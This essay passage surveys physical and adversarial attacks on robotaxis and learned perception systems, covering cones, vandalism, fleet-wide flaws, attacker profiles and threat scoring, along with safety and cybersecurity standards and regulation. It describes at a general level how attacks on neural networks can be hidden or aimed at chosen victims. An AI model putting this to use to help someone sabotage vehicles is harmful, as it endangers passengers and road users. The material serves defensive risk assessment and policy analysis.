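People have been interfering with self-driving cars for years. 9to5Google's *Unhappy Arizona residents slashing Waymo tires, derailing self-driving cars, more* reports at least 21 attacks on Waymo's vehicles in Arizona since 2017, though Jalopnik's headline, *Waymo's Self-Driving Vans Were Attacked at Least 21 Times in 2018*, puts them all in one year. People threw rocks and slashed tyres, and one man waved a handgun at a safety driver.

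In 2023 Safe Street Rebel, an activist group in San Francisco, discovered that a traffic cone on the bonnet disables a robotaxi. Taylor (2023), in *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*, describes the group's TikTok video showing how to do it. Within a few months the group had disabled dozens of cars this way, according to Urban@UW's *Armed with Traffic Cones, Protestors Are Immobilizing Driverless Cars* (2023), and each car stayed frozen until somebody removed the cone. One organiser said in an interview published by KQED that the group liked the image of an expensive machine "disabled by a common traffic cone".

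Some attacks were violent. In February 2024, a crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown smashed the windows of an empty Waymo and threw in a firework, which burned the car out (Aktuálně.cz, *Rozvášněný dav se vrhl na elektrický autonomní taxík. Auto zcela shořelo*, 2024). People burned more Waymos during protests in Los Angeles in June 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

Others used the car's caution to trap the people inside. In January 2026 a man punched the windows of a Waymo for six minutes while three passengers sat in it, according to SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026). The car would not move with him so close, and the company's support staff said they could not override it. In May, a man stopped another Waymo in San Francisco by grabbing its front bumper, and then he and a second man smashed the windscreen in front of the passenger, according to World Journal's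 *Waymo乘客凌晨遭襲受困 自駕計程車安全再受考驗*.

A man in Denver trapped and egged Waymo's cars about 30 times between September and late November 2026. Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos* describes how he stopped his Toyota in front of a robotaxi, put cones around it and threw the eggs.

None of these people had to fool a neural network. The cars stopped for cones and people, as their designers intended, and the weakness was in the rules for what to do next. *Beyond Crash* cites research that calls this weakness of cautious planners "semantic denial of service". A company that tested only whether its detector recognises cones would not find it.

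The sceptics are also right about ordinary failures. Since 2020, Waymo's cars have been in more than 1,600 collisions that led to police reports, according to Westword. Three were fatal, and Waymo was not considered at fault in any of them. SFist (2026) describes a CNN review of hundreds of incidents in which Waymo's cars allegedly entered construction zones, failed to yield to pedestrians or caused other trouble.

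### One flaw in thousands of cars

Those who take attacks more seriously reply that cars with the same software all make the same mistake, unlike human drivers. Recent recalls support this. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo drove into floodwater in San Antonio, and the current swept it into a creek. Within about three weeks, the company was recalling 3,800 robotaxis in six cities (Ferrell, 2026, *Waymo recalls robotaxi fleet after one drove into Texas floodwaters*). The June recall over construction zones covered all 3,871 cars with Waymo's fifth-generation software. Its sixth-generation vans, which have different sensors and software, did not share the fault (Fakti.bg, *Waymo замразява автономните си таксита поради сериозен проблем с безопасността*).

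A shared flaw doesn't let an attacker strike every car at once, though. A sticker affects only the cars that pass it, so attacking 100 junctions takes 100 stickers. To disrupt a whole fleet, an attacker needs a way to reach many cars at the same time.

GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, which draws on Fast Company's review of city documents, describes how a substation fire disrupted Waymo's robotaxis in San Francisco in December 2025. The fire cut power to more than 137,000 customers and switched off traffic lights. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a junction where everyone stops and takes turns, but many froze and waited for help from remote staff, who could not keep up. Cars stopped for two minutes or longer nearly 1,600 times, and people had to move about 60 cars by hand. One car blocked an ambulance for 40 minutes. A saboteur at the substation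 could have caused the same disruption without knowing anything about neural networks.

In a separate incident, more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in the Chinese city of Wuhan, some of them in fast traffic. Police blamed a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan* (2026). Both events show how much disruption an attacker could cause by gaining access to a whole fleet, though neither was a known attack.

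Shared software also lets a company repair every car with one update, which should shorten the time an attack remains useful. But some faults take months to fix. Waymo's cars still had trouble with construction zones five months after the June recall, when California's ban led the company to restrict its freeway service across the United States, according to Digital Journal's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026). An attacker would have had those five months to exploit the weakness.

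### Choosing a victim and hiding the attack

A bag over a stop sign endangers everyone at the junction, and a human driver may report it. Infrared light affects only cameras, and a laser can single out one car's lidar. *PHANTOM* (2025) uses anamorphic art, which forms a picture only from a particular viewpoint, so an attacker might aim it at traffic from one direction. These methods would suit someone who wanted to injure a particular passenger or discredit one company. Gilmer and colleagues accepted that a subtle attack may be easier to deny and may go unnoticed for longer.

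It is less clear that the attacker would be harder to identify. The Denver robotaxis filmed the man and his car, which police traced to a company that leases vehicles to Lyft drivers. Prosecutors had not charged him by early December because they saw no damage to the cars, and according to Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times*, they were collecting more evidence about damage. A person who aims a laser at passing robotaxis also risks being filmed. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign at night may avoid the cameras, but someone who removes the sign may avoid them too.

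After a crash, an investigator will notice a missing sign, but may take an adversarial sticker for ordinary graffiti and blame the crash on a software fault. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) goes further and bases its adversarial examples on natural damage. It is also extremely hard to prove that somebody calculated a pattern instead of guessing it, as Apruzzese and colleagues found with phishing pages. So adversarial examples are probably better at hiding that an attack took place than at hiding who did it.

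### What happens after publication

Publishing a method, as Safe Street Rebel did with its video, can make it easy for others to copy. The Denver man used cones three years later, but he may not have got the idea from the video, since Jalopnik reports that people in Phoenix had used similar tactics in 2021. Equipment for attacks on neural networks, such as the infrared torch and printed film, has also become cheaper.

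Expertise is still hard to acquire. Ningfei Wang's team needed advice from the original designers to rebuild published attacks, and even then few of the altered signs fooled a production car. Apruzzese and colleagues found that 51% of 88 papers on machine learning security came with public code. They also analysed a contest in which teams had to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors. The two-person winning team used only 320 queries but took 42 days, while a contestant working alone used 608 queries and finished in 12 days.

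Suppose developing a sign pattern that fools a popular car takes $50,000 worth of work and printing it costs $20. Anyone who then downloads the file can mount the attack for $20. This reply to the sceptics would therefore be much stronger if someone published a printable pattern that worked reliably on a current car. Even then, knocking over the sign would be cheaper, so the pattern would mainly attract people who wanted to hide the attack or affect only certain cars.

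### Faults that nobody intended

Looking for the worst case also uncovers faults that occur by accident, as when a fence confuses a stereo camera. In *PaniCar* (2025), security researchers studied how emergency vehicle lights affect driver-assistance systems.

Whether a worst-case test shows that a system is reliable in general depends on what the test searches for. Gilmer and colleagues tested the network that was then the most resistant to small changes in images of handwritten digits. When they drew random lines across the images, the median number of tries needed to cause an error was six, so resistance to small changes had not made the network reliable in general.

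Waymo would hardly have learned about its problems with floodwater or unlit traffic lights by testing tiny pixel changes. A test that searched for dangerous scenes might have revealed them, especially if it included the remote staff and simulated hundreds of cars requesting help at once. This reply therefore justifies testing the whole system in unusual situations, but does little to support the narrower tests that Gilmer and colleagues criticised.

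### A prankster, an extortionist and a state

Of the attackers in the table below, only the prankster has a clear record of attacking self-driving cars. The extortionist is hypothetical, and the evidence about states comes from other kinds of attack. The choice of methods and defences is a judgement based on that evidence.

| Attacker | Motive | Means | Best available method | Defences to put first |
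|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prankster | Amusement, anger or protest | A few dollars and no expertise | Cones, or standing in front of the car | A safe way to drive off, enough remote staff, recordings for the police |
| Extortionist | Money | A few skilled people and some months | Breaking into the computers that manage the fleet | Network security, signed software updates, fast repairs |
| State | Sabotage, military advantage or killing a chosen person | Specialists, laboratories and years of preparation | Satellite spoofing, a break-in or a backdoor | Independent sensors, checks on suppliers and training data, a simple backup controller |

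A more robust neural network would do almost nothing against the prankster, because the car already recognises the cone. Remote staff who can quickly guide the car away would help more, though the car may injure someone if it pushes past them. If a printable pattern that fools a popular car appeared online, checking signs against a map would become more important.

An extortionist has to threaten a large loss. The Denver eggings cost Waymo about $2,000 in total, or less than $70 each. GSMinfo puts the company's revenue at more than $350 million a year, so stopping the whole fleet would cost it roughly $1 million a day. An extortionist who demonstrated an attack with a sticker would also show the company which sign to inspect and what to fix, whereas one who locked the company out of its own computers would keep control after the demonstration. A series of crashes could still be a serious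 threat if the company feared that a regulator would suspend its service, so it matters a great deal how quickly the company can make repairs.

A state can buy the car, extract its networks and prepare a white-box attack, so keeping the model secret offers little protection. It may still prefer conventional methods, such as Stuxnet-style malware, false satellite signals or a hack like the one Tencent's researchers carried out on a Tesla. An adversarial example becomes more attractive when a state wants one person's death to look like an accident. Adaptive testing and a backup controller with its own sensor are most valuable against this attacker, who has the resources to study the defence.

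A company can wait until after the first few pranks to hire more remote staff, since the delay will cost it little more than some cleaning bills. But designers have to make decisions about sensors and training data before there is any record of attacks to guide them, because a company can't easily replace the sensors on thousands of cars or find out years later who altered its training data. They should base those decisions on how much harm an attack could do.

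## What do practitioners and regulators now do about it?

The car industry already has a formal procedure for weighing the harm an attack could do against the effort it would take. The procedure was developed in response to conventional hacking. It is hard to tell how often companies apply it to neural networks, because few researchers have asked them.

### What practitioners report

For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations. They report in the introduction that 25 of the 28 lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. In the results section they give 22 of 25, excluding three government bodies that didn't answer the question properly. Both shares are almost nine in ten.

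Only five organisations claimed a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and six were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst worried about phishing and malware and considered attacks on models "futuristic". Many analysts assumed popular machine learning libraries were already secure because large companies had published them.

The interviewers also asked which attack would do the most damage. Ten organisations chose poisoned training data, two chose adversarial examples and none chose adversarial examples in the physical world. Siva Kumar and colleagues suggest the last result may be because the organisations had no cars or drones. Ten were cybersecurity companies and five worked in healthcare, so the survey is useful as history but is weak evidence about vehicle makers.

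Newer work doesn't fill this gap. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites an earlier study of 72 practitioners, which found little awareness of security threats because getting the model to work came first. *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026) reports interviews with ten people in different development roles at one carmaker about data leakage, in which information from the test data gets into the training data. If neighbouring frames from one drive end up in both sets, for example, the network's accuracy looks better than it is. Leakage is a good reason to distrust a test score, but it involves no attacker. In aviation, the EU's safety agency, EASA (2026), has collected professionals' views on the ethics of AI, which is also a different subject.

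### A threat analysis for speed-limit reading

ISO/SAE 21434, the car industry's cybersecurity standard, sets out a procedure called threat analysis and risk assessment. As *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) explains, engineers describe the damage an attack could do, the threats that could lead to it and the paths an attacker could take. They then decide how to treat each risk.

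Some Level 2 cars, like the older Teslas that McAfee fooled with tape, set their cruise control's target speed from road signs. In such a car, the asset is the speed limit that the network passes to the cruise control, and the engineers want to protect its integrity. In the worst case, someone makes the network report 85 mph on a 35 mph road, the car speeds up and a person dies.

Engineers rate the impact in four categories (safety, financial, operational and privacy), according to *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025). A likely death gives the highest safety rating, "severe". They rate feasibility on five factors, and an annex to the standard suggests points for each, with more points for a harder attack. Up to 13 points means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The scores below are illustrative judgements for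 four ways to cause the same false reading:

| Factor | Tape, found by trial and error | Pattern designed on a substitute model | The same pattern, downloaded | Break-in to the car's computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time needed | 4 | 17 | 0 | 17 |
| Expertise | 3 | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| Knowledge of the system | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Opportunity | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 8 | 24 | 1 | 40 |
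| Feasibility | High | Low | High | Very low |
| Risk, from 1 to 5, if the impact is severe | 5 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

The strip of tape is a greater risk than the carefully designed pattern, as the sceptics would expect. But if somebody publishes a pattern that works on this car, the score drops from 24 to 1, so the engineers have to repeat the analysis when new research appears, even if the car hasn't changed.

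A company can avoid a risk, reduce it, share it (through insurance, for example) or accept it. If the engineers improved only the network, they would have to make the tape attack at least 12 points harder to bring its risk down to 3. Forcing the attacker to spend several months on the attack instead of a few weeks would add 13 points, but only until someone published the result.

The company could instead limit what a wrong reading can do. Suppose the car may lower its target speed by itself but has to ask the driver before raising it. The tape still fools the network just as easily, but the car speeds up only if the driver accepts 85 mph on a 35 mph road. If the engineers now judge the likely impact to be "moderate", the risk falls from 5 to 3. Checking the sign against a map would also help, except where roadworks have made the map out of date.

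Some risk remains. Drivers may get used to pressing the button without looking. An attacker could make a motorway sign look like a 30 mph sign, so that the car slows down in fast traffic. The car can reduce this danger by slowing gradually and warning the driver. The company must then decide whether to accept the remaining risk, and the standard recommends recording the argument and evidence in a cybersecurity case.

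The points measure an attacker's effort and give little indication of whether the attack works. Wang's team fooled a production car with only 2 of 30 combinations, yet a pattern that rarely works could get the same score as one that always does. The scores also depend heavily on the engineers' assumptions. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) rates an attack that hides a vehicle with a sticker as medium in feasibility, because the attacker has to get close to it. The paper rates poisoning the training data as high because injecting images is easy. That may be right for a company that collects pictures from the internet, but it is doubtful for one that uses only recordings from its own cars.

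### Two sets of rules for cars

Safety engineers follow their own standard, ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions in a car's electronics. They rate how severe the harm from a malfunction would be, how often the relevant driving situation occurs and how easily a driver could prevent the harm. Together, the ratings give a level from A to D, with the strictest requirements at D.

If a failure could kill someone and the driver could hardly prevent it, the result is D when the situation is common, such as driving past a speed limit sign. But if the engineers define the situation as driving past a sign with tape on the 3, they may give it the lowest exposure rating, and the result falls to A. That low rating makes sense if the tape got there by accident, but not if an attacker put it there.

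ISO 21448 covers systems that are unsafe even though nothing has broken, such as when a camera misreads a worn sign. Engineers who follow it look for such situations, including ones they don't yet know about, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse by the driver but leaves deliberate attacks to security standards. Pavlitska and colleagues note that neither ISO 21448 nor ISO 26262 explicitly mentions deep neural networks, though they say ISO 21448 covers weaknesses in sensors and machine learning.

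UN Regulation 155, which covers vehicle cybersecurity, is law in the European Union and Japan, among other places, but not in the United States. A manufacturer must show an approval authority that it manages cybersecurity throughout a vehicle's life, has assessed the risks to each vehicle type, and watches for new attacks. Most companies use ISO/SAE 21434 to do this. The regulation's list of example threats mainly covers servers, messages, software updates and code. The list includes interference with sensors but not altered road signs or poisoned training data, and the regulation sets no test for neural networks.

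A manufacturer's safety and security teams may both overlook tape on a road sign. The safety team may exclude it because somebody put it there on purpose, while the security team may be looking for forged messages and stolen keys, which an attacker with tape doesn't need. NHTSA's voluntary 2022 cybersecurity guidance explicitly lists altered road signs among the sensor risks that manufacturers should consider.

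Pavlitska and colleagues propose doing the safety and security analyses together, from the same description of the system. This can expose differences that separate teams would miss. In their example, implausible outputs such as false obstacles are a fairly minor safety problem because a driver may be able to regain control, but a larger security problem because an attacker can cause them deliberately. The example is a demonstration on paper, so it doesn't show that combining the analyses makes cars safer.

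Two newer documents deal with machine learning directly. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. It recommends robustness tests, more varied training data and redundancy, and Pavlitska and colleagues consider it the most comprehensive guidance on the risks of machine learning. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The standard lists adversarial weaknesses among the problems the argument must address.

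Neither document sets a pass mark, such as a maximum success rate for sticker attacks. A manufacturer can meet UL 4600 with a strong argument based on a backup controller or a weak one based on a test against known stickers, depending on how critically the assessor reads it. The standard is also voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

NIST AI 100-2, which the US standards agency updated in 2025, catalogues attacks on machine learning and ways to reduce the harm. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and by the stage at which they happen. Engineers could use it to fill the gaps in UN Regulation 155's list of threats. But it imposes no duties, and because it covers machine learning in general, it doesn't explain how a wrong label would affect a car's brakes.

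### Learned components in aircraft

Aviation authorities approve equipment before it flies and traditionally expect engineers to trace each part of a program back to a written requirement. EASA acknowledges that this is hard for a neural network, whose behaviour comes from its training data. It wants evidence about how the developers chose and labelled the data, how the network performs under disturbances, and how the operator will detect problems in service, including cyber threats.

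EASA sorts AI systems by the role of the human. Level 0 systems only process information and have no link to a decision. Level 1 systems assist people, as a runway camera would if it only advised the crew. Level 2 systems make decisions or act automatically under human oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention in real time. EASA warns that having a person in the loop isn't enough, and asks whether that person's role is realistic when something goes wrong.

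In November 2025, EASA published its first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI. They cover Levels 1 and 2 and systems that learn from data, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, and EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to build them into the rules for particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, it added proposed guidance on Level 3 and on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. In September 2026, EASA still presented all of this as proposals and guidance.

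In a 2024 roadmap, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in service, and favours starting with low-risk uses. A fixed network is much easier to approve because the version that flies is the one the engineers tested. There are no general rules for neural networks, so applicants have to agree with the FAA on what evidence it will accept for each product.

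Aviation also has a gap between safety and security. EASA's security requirement for large aeroplanes is about "intentional unauthorised electronic interactions", such as malware and forged data. Painting false runway markings is intentional and unauthorised, but it isn't electronic. The proposed AI rules may still cover such an attack, because they would require developers to state the conditions in which the network works. A system tested only on runways with normal markings would then need some way to recognise abnormal ones.

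### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Its fourth paragraph covers ordinary errors and faults, and mentions backup systems as one solution. The fifth covers attacks, and requires resilience against people who try to alter the system's behaviour. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components and adversarial examples.

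*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) makes a similar distinction between adversarial and natural causes of failure. The Act doesn't define "appropriate" and sets no minimum accuracy under attack. Those details are supposed to come from technical standards, which are late.

The delay led the EU to postpone the rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start date for high-risk systems in a list of sensitive uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

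Cars and aircraft are mostly outside these deadlines because the Act leaves products covered by certain older laws to be regulated under those laws. Article 15 doesn't apply to them directly, but the EU has to take the Act's high-risk requirements "into account" when it writes new rules for automated vehicles or aviation. *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, by the European transport body ERTICO, gives August 2028 as the date the duties reach vehicle safety components. The amended text doesn't support this date, because it exempts those products from the articles that contain the duties.

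| Learned component | How the AI Act affects it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Sign reader in a self-driving car | Through future vehicle rules | When the EU adopts them |
| Runway camera in an airliner | Through future aviation rules | When the EU adopts them |
| Safety component in industrial machinery | Through new requirements in machinery law | By 2 August 2028 |
| Pressure monitor that protects a public water supply | Article 15 applies directly | From 2 December 2027 |

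An alarm that uses machine learning in a water network may therefore be subject to stricter rules on adversarial examples than a robotaxi is. However, the Act's preamble excludes components used only for cybersecurity, so the requirement may not apply to a detector that only looks for intruders, though it does apply to one that monitors for dangerous pressure.

If a company puts one unit of a high-risk model on the market before the deadline, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The exemption may give some companies a reason to put off a redesign, even one that would make the system more secure.

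### Reporting a weakness

Researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software usually report it privately to the maker and publish the details after the maker has had time to fix it. The flaw gets a number in a public database and a severity score, as the one involving forged TCAS signals did. UN Regulation 155 requires carmakers to monitor such reports and to tell the approval authority their findings at least once a year.

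In 2020, Siva Kumar and colleagues wrote that the industry still lacked, among other things, ways to track, score and patch machine learning flaws. One difficulty is deciding what counts as a flaw. Tencent's gamepad attack on a Tesla relied on specific software weaknesses that Tesla could remove. But almost every neural network has adversarial examples, so the maker learns nothing new from a report that one exists. If the example is a road sign, the maker may also reply, as Mobileye did, that a person could misread it too.

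A more useful report gives the car's model and software version, the sign, the distances, the lighting, and how many times the researchers drove toward the sign. Above all, it describes what the car did, so the maker can reproduce the result and judge the danger. If a report gives only the share of frames that fooled a substitute network, the maker still has to do most of the work to find out how the car would respond.

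Another difficulty with disclosure is that it can help attackers as well as owners. Wang's team agreed not to identify the cars in its rooftop tests, which makes the two successful signs harder to misuse. But people who own the model labeled Car 2 don't know that it was tested, and other researchers can't check whether a later update has fixed the problem.

### Repairing a trained model

The quickest repair is often made outside the neural network. For example, engineers can require the driver to confirm a higher speed, then test that rule with every possible speed limit. If they retrain the network instead, any of its parameters may change, which may alter its response to any image.

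Suppose the old network misreads 50 of 10,000 test photographs. The new one also misreads 50, but 30 of them are photographs that the old network got right. Its accuracy is still 99.5%. If a million cars each pass 20 signs a day and the photographs are representative, the update causes

20,000,000 × 30 / 10,000 = 60,000

new misreadings a day, while correcting the same number of old ones. Engineers therefore need to compare the two networks photograph by photograph and look at what the new errors have in common. Thirty scattered errors may be tolerable, but thirty misread school-zone signs would not be.

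They also have to attack the retrained network with new stickers designed to fool it, and then test the network in a simulator and on a real car.

The company can next run the new network in the background on some customers' cars, where it reads signs but controls nothing, and examine cases where the two versions disagree. It can then release the update to a small share of the fleet and keep the old version ready in case of trouble. These steps are good at finding ordinary mistakes but won't reveal much about attacks, since few if any of those cars will pass a sign that someone has altered.

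Approval can add further delay. Under UN Regulation 156, which covers software updates, a manufacturer must check whether an update affects anything the authority approved, and may need a new approval if it does. In the United States, a repair for a safety defect counts as a recall even if the car downloads it. Changes to certified aircraft software generally need approval before use in flight, so an airline may have to warn its crews or switch off a function in the meantime.

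Some vulnerable cars are never fixed. The Teslas that McAfee fooled were about four years old when it published the attack, and Tesla had no plans to change them. Cars of that age often stay on the road for more than another decade, so a company that relies on updates for security also has to decide how long it will keep providing them.
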